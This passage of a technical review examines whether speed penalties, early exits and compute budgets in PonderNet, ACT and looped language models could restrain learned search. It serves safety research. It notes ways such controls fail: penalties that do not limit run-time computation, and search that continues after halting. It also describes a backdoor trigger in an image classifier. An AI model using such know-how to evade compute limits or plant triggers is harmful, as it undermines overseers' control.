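Among networks that always stop at the same step, the one that stops immediately has the lowest penalty. But the network from the earlier example, which runs for 2.28 steps on average, has less than half that penalty.

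This matters most on easy inputs. Suppose the first step produces the right answer and later steps leave it unchanged. The task loss is then the same wherever the network stops, and the KL term is lowest when the halting distribution matches the prior, so the network runs 0.73 unnecessary steps on average. With λ_p = 0.1 and a cap of 20 steps, the prior's mean is about 7.2 steps, and always stopping at step 1 gives a KL divergence of 2.17 nats. In effect, the loss favours idle steps up to roughly the prior's mean. It also doesn't restrict what the network computes in them, so the KL term is weakest as a defence against learned search when computations are short.

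For long computations it does work as a speed penalty, and the authors list among its benefits an incentive not to ponder for longer than the prior. In practice, β also makes all of these differences small. At β = 0.01, the gap between 0.63 and 0.26 nats shrinks to 0.0037, while guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a loss of 0.69. Where the answer depends on further steps, the task loss will usually determine whether the network takes them.

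The reward applies to each input separately, even when the right number of steps is obvious. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) argue that this pushes easy and hard words towards similar halting distributions. They propose applying the prior to the halting distribution averaged over a batch instead.

### Parity under different priors

Banino and colleagues chose parity from Graves's four tasks because it had gained the most from adaptive computation. They used the same small recurrent network and tried ten values of λ_p. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It failed only at λ_p = 0.9, where the prior's mean is about one step.

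The KL penalty is too small to explain this failure. Always stopping at step 3 under that prior would give a KL of about 4.7 nats, which adds 0.047 to the loss, while solving the task removes about 0.69. A more likely cause is the way the halting distribution weights the loss at each step. A network that starts near this prior puts 90% of the weight on step 1, 9% on step 2 and less than 1% on step 3, so improving the later steps barely reduces the loss. ACT's failure at τ = 0.1 looked similar.

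At λ_p = 0.1, the uncapped prior has a mean of 10 steps, but the networks settled at about 3. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is robust to a badly chosen prior, but it is also evidence that something other than the penalty shortened the computation. Any halting distribution with a mean of 3 steps has a KL divergence of at least about 0.47 nats from that prior, while matching the prior would give zero. The KL term therefore favoured more steps, so the reduction must have come from the task loss or the course of training. It may be that a network with its halting probability concentrated on a few steps has fewer predictions to get right. A falling step count in a network with a speed penalty doesn't prove that the penalty caused the fall.

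The comparison with ACT probably overstates PonderNet's advantage somewhat. In the PonderNet paper, ACT solved parity at only a few of the 20 penalties tried, all of them at or below 0.02, and results varied greatly between random seeds. Both Graves and Fojo and colleagues had much more success with penalties in that range. PonderNet's three steps were also more than the minimum, since two had been enough for a fixed network.

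### Longer inputs

In a second parity experiment, the vectors had 96 entries instead of 64. The networks were trained on vectors with 1 to 48 nonzero entries and tested on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet's accuracy was almost perfect, and its average number of steps rose to about 5, while ACT's accuracy stayed at chance.

This is a very good result for a method meant to adapt computation to difficulty, but it is a problem for the proposal to restrain search with a speed penalty. The penalty exists only in the training loss, where it influences which parameters gradient descent finds. After training, the halting head still responds to the network's current state, and the network incurs no penalty for continuing. PonderNet learned a rule for when to stop, which produced about three steps on the inputs in the first experiment and about five on these harder ones.

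A penalty applied during training therefore doesn't limit computation on harder inputs later. A model that searched only briefly on its training inputs would receive a small penalty, and the same search could run for much longer on a difficult problem after deployment. Limiting that requires a cap at run time, which PonderNet allows because N can be set to any constant at evaluation, or left unlimited. But a cap also removes the extra steps that probably made the longer inputs solvable.

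The experiment is also relevant to the 2019 hypothesis that a penalty on computation time favours heuristics. A collection of heuristics tuned to inputs with 48 or fewer nonzero entries would probably have failed on inputs with 96. The networks' near-perfect accuracy suggests that they learned a general procedure that they could run for longer, despite the penalty. However, the penalty was very small, and computing parity involves no search.

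### Question answering and linked memories

Banino and colleagues also tested PonderNet on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks based on short stories. They compared it with the Universal Transformer, which has the same architecture but uses ACT to control its steps. Both solved all 20 tasks. The average error was 0.15% for PonderNet and 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, a difference well within the reported variation. PonderNet took 1,658 steps, about a sixth of the Universal Transformer's 10,161.

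Some of this gap may come from how steps are counted for the two methods. ACT can stop at a different point for each item in a sequence, while PonderNet recommends stopping once for the whole input and doesn't define the steps in its totals.

The last task, paired associative inference, requires linking separate memories. The network's memory holds 16 sequences of three images, A, B and C, stored only as the pairs A-B and B-C. A direct question asks for an image's partner in one stored pair. An indirect question shows A and asks which of two images belongs with it, the correct answer C or an image from a different sequence. Because A and C are not stored as a pair, the network has to connect them through B.

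| Question | Universal Transformer | MEMO | PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 97.43% | 99.82% | 98.01% |
| B to C | 98.28% | 99.76% | 97.43% |
| A to C | 85.60% | 98.26% | 97.86% |

MEMO is a network designed for this task. The Universal Transformer answered direct questions about as well as PonderNet, but its score fell by about 12 points on the indirect ones, while PonderNet's barely fell. Averaging the loss over steps and adding a small penalty for computation therefore did not prevent PonderNet from chaining one memory to another. This task is closer to reasoning than parity is, but following a link from A through B to C is still a two-stage lookup, not a search through plans.

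Neither experiment shows what a heavier charge would do. The authors searched over λ_p and reported the best settings, with β at 0.01 throughout.

### The prior also decides what gets trained

PonderNet's halting distribution determines both when the network stops and how strongly the loss weights each step's prediction during training. A prior that favours early stopping therefore penalises late steps and also leaves them less trained.

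Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated the two jobs in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They trained small looped transformers with at most six steps to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Some models learned a halting head with a PonderNet-style loss. Others had no halting head, and their loss weighted each step by a fixed amount from the same prior. These models stopped when the gap between their two highest answer scores was large enough.

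With a geometric prior of 0.3, the fixed-weight models reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.38 steps and 99% with 1.55. Models with a simple linear halting head needed 2.80 steps for 95%, and those with a larger halting head needed 3.58. Neither reached 98% at any number of steps, even though the comparison gave the halting heads an advantage because the researchers picked the best β for each.

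The halting heads learned to give harder expressions more steps, but the predictions at those steps weren't good enough. When Popescu and colleagues froze a fixed-weight model and trained a new halting head on it, the head worked well. A new head brought no improvement on a model that had originally trained together with a halting head, apparently because learning when to stop had interfered with learning to solve the problem.

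Even with fixed weights, a strong preference for early steps lowered the highest achievable accuracy. As the prior's parameter rose towards 0.7, almost all of the training weight fell on the first step and the later steps got worse. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language-model pretraining, where geometric priors led to a higher training loss than a uniform one.

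This makes any capability loss under a speed penalty harder to interpret. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, a penalty lowers performance because heuristics replace search that would have worked better. In PonderNet, some of the loss comes from steps that never received enough training. This undertraining might limit long searches more than the penalty itself does, but it would also limit every other long computation. It may also be only partial, because all steps share the same weights and training the first three partly trains the fifth, as the results on longer parity inputs suggest.

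### Unstable stopping on binary addition

PonderNet's success on longer parity inputs does not carry over to every task. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. They compared fixed and random step counts with two learned stopping rules, one of them PonderNet-style.

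The other learned rule, RL-Halting, uses reinforcement learning. It samples one stopping point for each training example and scores only the prediction at that step. It then makes that stopping point more likely if the loss was lower than usual and less likely if it was higher.

| Steps in training | Accuracy on longer numbers | Longest numbers with at least 90% accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
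|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 25 digits | 7.4 points |
| Random, 15 to 25 | 34.2% | 25 digits | 4.7 points |
| PonderNet-style | 29.4% | 20 digits | 15.1 points |
| RL-Halting | 45.0% | 30 digits | 2.7 points |

An answer counts as correct in these accuracies if it appears after any number of steps up to two more than the number of digits, so they measure whether the network can compute the sum, not whether it stops at the right time. When RL-Halting used its own most probable stopping point, its accuracy was 39.2%.

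The PonderNet-style networks were sensitive to the order of the training data, and their halting distributions often collapsed, so the networks stopped at nearly the same step every time. Kuo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as one possible cause. If early batches favour a certain step, that step gets more weight in the loss, so its predictions improve and the network becomes even more likely to stop there.

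Another of their experiments supports the idea that the learned weights are the problem. Networks that averaged the loss over a fixed window of steps around the number of digits varied by only 3.9 points between runs, though their average accuracy was 27.6%. Averaging losses across steps was therefore stable as long as the network couldn't change how the losses were weighted.

The per-step penalty probably did not cause the collapse. Kuo and colleagues describe the regularizer of their PonderNet-style baseline as an entropy reward with a coefficient of 0.01, and mention no geometric prior. In the formula above, this corresponds to a per-step penalty of zero, leaving only the reward for spread, and the collapse happened despite that reward. The apparent lack of a prior also means the experiment tests PonderNet's way of training a halting head more than its full penalty.

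RL-Halting also needs a reward for spread. Without one, it too settled on a small, nearly fixed number of steps, and accuracy on longer numbers fell to 12.5%. A reward 100 times the usual size reduced accuracy to 31.4%. Stability did not always indicate a good solution. On a sequence-copying task, RL-Halting varied little between runs but reached only 43.2%, compared with 68.7% for networks whose number of training steps matched the input length.

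On longer additions, RL-Halting moved its stopping probability towards later steps, much as PonderNet did on parity. It does this without a penalty on steps, and it isn't intended to save computation. The paper does not test whether it would remain stable if each step were penalized.

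## Early exits from deep networks

ACT and PonderNet apply the same weights repeatedly, but most deep networks run a series of different layers once each. Such a network can also stop early if engineers attach a small classifier, called an exit, to an intermediate layer. When an exit's confidence score is high enough, the network returns its prediction and skips the remaining layers.

Most early-exit networks have no speed penalty. Training makes the exits accurate, and engineers decide afterwards how confident an exit has to be.

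### Exit losses and thresholds

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, add exits to image classifiers and train all of them together by minimizing a weighted sum of their losses:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N

Here L_n is the cross-entropy loss at exit n, and w_n is a weight that the engineers fix in advance. During training, every input passes through every layer.

At run time, the network computes the entropy, or spread, of the class probabilities at each exit and stops if the entropy is below a threshold. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03. With a threshold of 0.2, the first input would exit and the second would continue.

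Teerapittayanon and his co-authors tried many thresholds on the trained networks and chose ones that gave a large speed-up with little loss of accuracy. LeNet classified handwritten digits, and the other two networks classified small photographs.

| Network | Inputs leaving at the first exit | Inputs using the whole network | Accuracy without and with exits | Speed-up on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
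| LeNet | 94.3% | 5.6% | 99.20%, 99.25% | 5.4× |
| AlexNet | 65.6% | 9.2% | 78.38%, 79.19% | 1.5× |
| ResNet-110 | 41.5% | 44.7% | 80.70%, 79.17% | 1.9× |

### Why an exit loss is not a speed penalty

The weighted sum rewards a network for good early answers, which is different from penalizing late ones. Suppose, for example, that a network has exits after layers 4, 8 and 12, with their losses weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the losses of three such networks on one input.

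| Network | Loss at layer 4 | Loss at layer 8 | Loss at layer 12 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers early, then stays the same | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B: answers well only at the end | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| C: answers early, then keeps improving | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Network A has a lower training loss than B, so training does push answers into the early layers. But C, which uses all twelve layers productively, has the lowest loss of the three. Its loss is 0.14 whether a threshold later stops it at layer 4 or at layer 12, and it would be the same if the exits came after layers 40, 80 and 120.

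A charge of 0.02 per layer would change the result. Running network C from layer 4 to layer 12 lowers its prediction loss by 0.15 but would add 0.16 in charges, so stopping at layer 4 would be slightly better.

So if B's late layers contained a learned search, an exit loss would not require gradient descent to remove it. Training could add a quick heuristic for the first exit and keep the search for the last one, as in network C. The heuristic and the search might compete for capacity in the early layers, which have to support both, but this would discourage the search much less than a penalty for running it.

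The weights affect how strongly training favours early answers. On a simplified AlexNet with two exits, weights of 1.0 for the first and 0.3 for the last gave about 1% higher accuracy than equal weights. Teerapittayanon and colleagues report that heavier early weights produce more discriminative features in the early layers and let more inputs exit there. *Fast Intent Classification for Spoken Language Understanding* (2019) likewise uses weights that fall linearly with depth.

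Other designs favour the later layers. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) multiplies each exit's prediction error by a weight that rises gradually during training until it equals the share of the full network's computation needed to reach that exit. An exit that needs 90% of the computation finishes with six times the weight of one that needs 15%, so training puts more emphasis on accuracy at the later exits and does not penalise the computation they use.

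### Thresholds in language models

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM; Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied early exits to text generation, where the model can stop at a different layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its training loss also gives later layers more weight, in proportion to layer number, and mostly preserves the full model's performance.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" (CALM) first measured how much computation a perfect exit rule could save. In an eight-layer model that summarized news articles, each token exited at the earliest layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. This took an average of only 1.53 layers per token and lowered the summary score from 38.32 to 38.24. In practice, the last layer's prediction isn't available until that layer has run, so CALM uses confidence measures to decide when to exit, which made the model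 up to about three times faster.

CALM sets its thresholds after training, using a set of sample prompts. Users choose how far the shortened model's text may differ from the full model's on average, and the calibration method guarantees that the difference stays within that limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. Users can instead limit how much quality drops, as measured against reference answers.

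Matching the full model's output is a strange target for safety, because if the full model had learned to pursue the wrong objective, a well-calibrated early-exit version would produce nearly the same text with fewer layers.

A threshold chosen after training does not affect what the model learned, only which layers run. Learned search in the late layers would remain available for any input where the early exits had low confidence, and these are probably the difficult inputs where search is most useful.

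Later methods adjust thresholds after training in other ways. *Adaptive Deep Neural Network Inference Optimization with EENet* (2023) uses the trained network's predictions on validation data to fit them to a budget for average computation. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) keeps updating its threshold while the model generates text. The survey *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks* (2021) describes some work that instead learns the network's weights and exit policy jointly.

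*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim et al., 2025) argues that early-exit methods for language models, such as CALM and LayerSkip (2024), often need separate training phases that can degrade performance. It proposes learning during pretraining how much computation each token gets.

### Right early, wrong at the end

*Shallow-Deep Networks* also uses its exits to study how later layers change a prediction. Kaya and colleagues say that a network "overthinks" an input when an early exit already classifies it correctly. The remaining layers then waste computation and sometimes replace the right answer with a wrong one.

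Their main example was VGG-16, an image classifier with 59% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They froze the network and trained six exits on its intermediate layers. The first exit, at about 15% of the full computation, classified 24% of the images correctly. For 16% of all images, at least one exit was right but the final answer was wrong. These images made up about two fifths of the network's errors, and the share reached about half in other cases.

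The 16% overstates how much accuracy a network could gain by stopping earlier, because it counts an image if any of the six exits is right, and there is no perfect way to tell which exit to trust. With the frozen network, the best confidence threshold raised accuracy only to 60.4%. The correct early predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so they rarely triggered an exit.

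Training the network and its exits together worked better. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy when the threshold limited average computation to a fraction of the original network's.

| Images | Original network | At most 25% of computation | At most 50% | At most 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.1% | 85.4% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.9% | 55.5% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
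| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 58.6% | 36.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

A moderate limit cost little or nothing, but the tightest one cost about 8 points on the easiest task and 22 on the hardest.

Kaya and his co-authors also tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a malicious trainer builds into a network and can activate with a secret trigger. Their trigger, a small white square in the corner of an image, made the network answer "dog" 98% of the time. The fourth exit still classified 87% of the triggered images correctly, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the end. When the network stopped at the first exit with a confidence above 0.8, its accuracy on these images rose to 84%.

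This is a good example of early stopping removing an unwanted behaviour. However, the backdoor was a simple association between a square and a label, and the attacker did not account for the exits during training. An attacker who did could probably make the trigger work in earlier layers.

### A ponder cost for layers

*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* penalizes depth during training by adding ACT's ponder cost to ResNet-101, an image classifier made of 33 residual units in four blocks. Each unit adds a correction to its input. Nearly all units take the same amount of computation, so the number of units used is a fairly accurate measure of the total. Each block has its own halting decision, and the loss includes the ponder costs of all four blocks.

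Most of the reduction came from the third block, which has 23 units:

| Time penalty τ | Units run in the third block | Accuracy with ACT | Accuracy of a fixed network of similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 17.9 | 75.37% | 75.88% |
| 0.001 | 13.7 | 75.05% | 75.69% |
| 0.005 | 5.9 | 73.95% | 74.34% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 73.11% | 73.03% |

The full network reached 76.01% accuracy. With τ at 0.005, the four blocks ran an average of 3.0, 4.0, 5.9 and 3.0 units, and the counts hardly varied between images. ResNet-50, a standard shallower network, has 3, 4, 6 and 3 units in its blocks. The ponder cost had in effect turned one standard architecture into another, but the result was slightly less accurate than a ResNet-50 trained directly.

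The penalty clearly reduced the network's depth. If it had also led the network to find unusually good heuristics, the network should have beaten a fixed network of the same depth. It did so only at the highest penalty, and by less than 0.1 points.

Part of the reduction may have come from poor training of the late units. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* describes "dead" units that the network stops using early in training. These units get too little training signal to become useful, so the saving in ponder cost outweighs any initial benefit from running them. Graves's recurrent networks did not have this problem because all their steps share weights. To reduce it, the paper starts from a pretrained ResNet-101 and sets the halting scores low enough that the network initially uses about 21 units in a long block.

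The spatial version of the method makes a separate halting decision for each position in the image, so it can use less computation on the background. On ImageNet, at the resolution used in training, it did about as well as fixed networks that used a similar amount of computation. It was more useful for detecting objects in large images, where it scored 29.04 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 29.24 for the full network, while using 72% as much computation for feature extraction.

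Separate layers also limit depth, because a ResNet has no units to run after its last one. Recurrent networks with a ponder cost have no such built-in limit. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, trained such networks on small mazes and found that they ran for more steps than in training when given larger ones.

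### Charging the exit policy

Another way to price depth is to train only the rule that decides when to stop. Bolukbasi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference*, start with a finished image classifier and train an exit policy to minimize

expected running time + λ × expected extra errors.

An extra error occurs when the early answer is wrong and the full network's answer would have been right. The weight λ converts extra errors into time. Suppose the full network takes 10 milliseconds, an early exit takes 4, and λ is 20. If exiting causes an extra error, its total penalty is 4 + 20 = 24, more than the full network's 10, so the policy should continue. Otherwise the penalty is 4, and the policy should exit. If λ were 5, even an exit that caused an extra error would have a penalty of 9, so the policy should always exit early.

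The policy learns to predict the better choice, mainly from the entropy of the early prediction, because there is no way to check at run time whether an answer is wrong. The running time includes the time the policy takes. The objective doesn't reward an early exit for being right when the full network is wrong, so it leaves out the accuracy that Kaya and colleagues hoped to recover.

The savings were modest. The policy made GoogLeNet 9% faster and ResNet-50 8% faster with a loss of one percentage point in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. With a loss of five points, the speed-ups were 33% and 22%, respectively.

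This objective does penalize running time, but gradient descent never applies the penalty to the classifier's own weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues present leaving the original network intact as an advantage, since it lets engineers use existing models. But it is a serious limitation for discouraging learned search, because the network has already been trained without a time penalty.

### Fixed budgets

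A fixed compute budget affects the model throughout training without adding a penalty to the loss. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) limits how many tokens each block of a language model may process. A small learned router scores every token, and only the highest-scoring ones pass through the block, while the rest skip it unchanged. In the best configuration, every other block processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence (12.5%) and the remaining blocks processed all of them, so the average token went through about 56% of the blocks.

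Exactly 256 tokens go through each restricted block whatever the router's scores are, so the model can't reduce its loss by using less than this budget. The router learns only which tokens benefit most from the block. Choosing tokens at random instead made the models drastically worse.

Learned routing saved computation without reducing quality. One model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model trained with the same total computation, and its training steps ran more than 60% faster. Developers could instead use the saved computation to train a larger model, which improved the training objective by up to 1.5%.

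Raposo and colleagues found that extra computation helped more when it added depth than when it added width. An efficiency budget could therefore lead developers to build deeper models, with more serial steps available for search. The budget also limits total computation without limiting the depth available to any one token. Some tokens went through every block, and a preliminary analysis suggested that these had harder predictions.

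The limit is also less strict when the model generates text. Picking the top 256 tokens requires the whole sequence, including tokens the model has not yet written, so the model predicts whether each token would have been among the top 256. These predictions are at least 97% accurate, but the rule does not stop more than 256 tokens from going through if an unusual text makes many of them score highly.

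Mixture-of-Recursions applies a similar budget to a block of layers that can run several times. With a maximum of three passes, all tokens get the first, two thirds get the second and one third get the third, for an average of two. Bae and colleagues report that, at sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, it predicts better and generates faster than ordinary transformers and fixed-recursion models trained with the same amount of computation. Here the maximum limits each token's depth, but a token incurs no penalty for using the third pass.

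In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, a cap of 2.5 bits of search per instance has the same effect as a charge of 0.5 when there are 10 instances. With 20 instances, the charge leaves 5 bits of search and a total of 8.75 bits, while the same cap would reduce the total to about 7.2. Because a charge lets the model keep more search where search is more useful, a cap is the more reliable restraint, but only if developers set it below the amount the model would otherwise use.

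## Halting heads in looped language models

A looped language model is a transformer that runs each token through the same block of layers several times. Each pass is called an iteration. Looping adds depth without more parameters. A halting head can stop different tokens after different numbers of iterations. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of weight sharing and serial depth to favour learned search.

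### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues introduced the design in *Universal Transformers* (2018). Their model repeatedly applies the same weights to refine its representations of all positions in a sequence in parallel, and ACT determines when to stop for each position separately. Halting improved accuracy on several small, structured tasks but made machine translation slightly worse. Later versions often kept the shared weights and dropped ACT, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

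Recurrent-depth models vary the number of iterations without a halting head. *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025. They drew the number of training iterations from a Poisson distribution, so the model learned to work at many depths, and running more iterations at test time improved its results. The model can stop iterating on a token once further iterations no longer change its prediction much.

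In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues from ByteDance and several universities applied learned halting at a much larger scale. They trained Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, starting with eight iterations per token but switching to four when training became unstable. The smaller model scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer with almost three times as many parameters, scored 59.6%. The training data also differed, so looping may not explain the whole gap.

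In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looping did not help a model store more facts. Looped and ordinary models both held about two bits per parameter. The looped models were much better at combining facts, which suggests that the extra iterations do serial reasoning of some kind.

### Ouro's two training stages

In the first stage, Ouro's halting head and language model train together. The loss for each token is

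Σ p_t · ℓ_t − β · H(p)

where p_t is the probability of stopping at iteration t, ℓ_t is the prediction loss there and H(p) is the entropy of the halting distribution. This is PonderNet's loss with a uniform prior. It rewards spread in the stopping time but charges nothing per iteration. Zhu and colleagues chose it so that the difficulty of the input would determine the depth, without a general preference for less computation.

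They included the entropy reward to keep the halting distribution from collapsing onto the last iteration. Later iterations usually predict a little better, which sets off the same kind of feedback loop that Kuo and colleagues suspected in PonderNet-style networks. *CHASE* (2026), which adds halting heads to looped state-space models, also reports that a small entropy weight can let the distribution collapse, while a large one constrains it too much.

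In the second stage, the researchers freeze the language model and train only the head. They measure the improvement I, which is how much the latest iteration reduced the prediction loss, or zero if the loss did not fall. The head's target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The threshold of 0.005 works as a soft price for an iteration. If the loss fell by 0.1, the target is 0.99, so the token should almost certainly continue.

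However, the target never gets close to zero. If an iteration brings no improvement, w is still σ(−0.25), or about 0.44. Even if a token stopped improving immediately, a head that matched this target would stop it with a probability of only 0.56 at each iteration. The cumulative stopping probability would be 0.56, 0.81 and 0.92 after one, two and three iterations, so a rule that stops at 90% would run three of the four iterations on a token that needed only one.

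Like the exit policies of Bolukbasi and colleagues, this second stage does not apply its penalty to the weights that process the text, so the penalty does not push gradient descent to remove a search from them.

### Predicting four iterations and running eight

In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Tsung-Han Wu, Minsuk Heo and Kenny Tan of Apple tested how much computation halting heads save. They pretrained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and up to eight iterations, and repeated most configurations with three random seeds. They measured quality in bits per byte, the prediction loss for each byte of text, where lower is better. Their smallest and largest models differed by 0.24 bits per byte.

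They compared PonderNet's per-step loss with the mixture loss, which scores a single prediction made from a blend of the states. Both include PonderNet's KL term, with a geometric prior whose mean is about three iterations.

Heads trained with the mixture loss predicted 3.6 to 3.8 expected steps. When Wu and colleagues ran the models with a 90% exit rule, tokens took 7.6 to 7.9 iterations, so the heads saved almost no computation.

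The paper illustrates the discrepancy with one token. The head gives it a 33% probability of stopping at iteration 1, 15% at iteration 2 and 18% at iteration 8, with the rest spread over the iterations between. The average stopping point is 3.7 iterations. But the exit rule stops the token only when the running total of these probabilities reaches 90%, and the total is 82% after seven iterations, so the token runs all eight.

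Any token with more than 10% of its probability on the last iteration will do the same, however low its average is. This happens because the trained heads put more probability on the late iterations than the prior does. A head that matched the prior exactly would reach 90% at iteration 6.

Lowering the threshold makes tokens stop sooner but worsens the predictions. With a 50% threshold, tokens ran for about three iterations, and the loss was 0.14 to 0.21 bits per byte higher than that of a baseline run for the same number of iterations. The baseline is a looped model of the same size without a halting head, trained with random numbers of iterations.

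Wu and colleagues traced this failure to the mixture loss, which never evaluates the state from a single iteration on its own. Even after all eight iterations, reading only the last state instead of the average raised the loss by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte. For models trained with the per-step loss, the same change made almost no difference. PonderNet's exit rule, which samples a stopping point, does reduce the mixture models' realized steps to the expected number, but it also raises the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte.

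The gap Graves found between expected and realized steps in small recurrent networks therefore also appears in language models with a standard loss and exit rule. Anyone monitoring such a model's computation would have to count the steps it actually runs.

### How a stronger charge changes the model

Training with the per-step loss makes single iterations usable, but tokens stop early only if the prior is strong. The prior's stopping probability is 1/4, so by the expansion of the KL term for PonderNet, each expected iteration after the first adds −β ln(3/4) ≈ 0.29β nats to the loss. This is about 0.003 nats at β = 0.01 and 0.03 at β = 0.1.

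With the lower ponder penalty, the expected number of steps in a 140-million-parameter model rose from about 3.0 early in training to 5.6. The 370-million-parameter models still ran more than six iterations when the exit rule required only 5% of the stopping probability. With the higher penalty and an exit threshold of 30%, the per-step models ran about three iterations.

The penalty also changed how well the model predicts at each depth. The table gives the loss of the 140-million-parameter models when every token runs the same number of iterations. The β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 rows each come from a single training run.

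| Training | Charge per iteration (nats) | Loss after 1 iteration | After 3 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a head | none | 1.3818 | 1.2415 | 1.2155 |
| Per-step, β = 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.7139 | 1.5015 | 1.2039 |
| Per-step, β = 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.3169 | 1.2250 | 1.2154 |
| Per-step, β = 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.2608 | 1.2278 | 1.2255 |

With a heavier penalty, the model predicts much better after one iteration and slightly worse after eight. At β = 1.0, the last five iterations together improve the loss by only 0.002, so training has moved nearly all the useful computation into the first three. This is the intended effect of a speed penalty, but the computation has not necessarily become simpler. Each iteration runs a whole block of layers, and the penalty per iteration is the same whether the block has two layers, as in the smallest model, or eight, as in the largest. The penalty also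 excludes the layers before and after the repeated block.

The speed penalty alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the stopping probabilities also weight the training losses. With a weak prior, the late iterations get most of that weight. A strong prior keeps enough probability on the early iterations to train them properly, and Wu and colleagues think this weighting is why the prior has to be strong. The same increase in β did not improve the early iterations of models trained with the mixture loss. After one iteration, the small mixture model's loss was 1.81 at β = 0.01 and 1.85 at β = 0.1.

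Raising the cap to 16 gave a more encouraging result for a speed penalty. Between iterations 6 and 16, the per-step model with β = 0.1 improved by less than 0.001 bits per byte, while the baseline improved by 0.024. PonderNet's parity networks had used extra steps productively on longer inputs, despite a small penalty. Here, a stronger penalty left the model with almost no benefit on average from running longer, so a developer who later raised the limit would gain little. A few tokens could still benefit a lot.

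ACT responded much more abruptly to its time penalty, τ. Wu and colleagues trained small looped models with values of τ from 0.0001 to 1. Up to 0.003, tokens ran almost all eight iterations. At 0.01 and 0.03, they could average about 7.4. At 0.1 and above, every token stopped after one iteration under all but the strictest exit rule, and the loss was about 0.05 bits per byte higher than with the lowest penalty. At a penalty of 0.03 per iteration, the expected number of steps was 7.3 in ACT and 4.3 in the per-step model of the same size. Developers therefore could not predict from the penalty alone how much a given model would cut its computation.

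### What batching does to the saving

At about three realized iterations, the per-step models beat the baseline by about 0.02 bits per byte. Part of this lead came from giving more iterations to tokens that needed them. When Wu and colleagues kept the same iteration counts but assigned them to tokens at random, the model lost about two fifths of its lead.

Much of the rest came from a weak baseline that had rarely trained at three or fewer iterations. After the researchers retrained the baseline with an average of four iterations instead of eight, the smallest model's lead fell from 0.0205 to 0.0064.

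Servers usually generate text for many users in one batch, which removes most of the remaining advantage because each pass through the model continues until its slowest token stops. The table compares the average token with a batched pass over 32 sequences. The leads are reductions in bits per byte relative to the original baseline at the same number of iterations.

| Parameters | Expected steps | Realized steps | Iterations per batched pass | Lead at realized steps | Lead at batched iterations |
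|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 | 0.0205 | 0.0004 |
| 370 million | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 | 0.0219 | 0.0010 |
| 770 million | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 | 0.0246 | 0.0030 |

The 370-million-parameter model generated text about 1.6 times as fast as it did with all eight iterations. If every token had run for the average number of iterations, it would have been about 2.3 times as fast. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in the larger Ouro model. At a threshold that preserved its quality, tokens skipped about a tenth of their iterations, but a pass over 32 tokens skipped only about 1%.

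Batching affects whether halting limits search, as well as how fast the model runs. When a token stops, the model keeps the prediction from that iteration but continues to process the token through the remaining iterations with the rest of the batch. It also keeps writing the token's keys and values, the stored vectors that give later tokens access to earlier ones. This extra computation can't change the stopped token's prediction, but it can influence predictions for later tokens. If the computation included a search, the search would continue after the halting decision.

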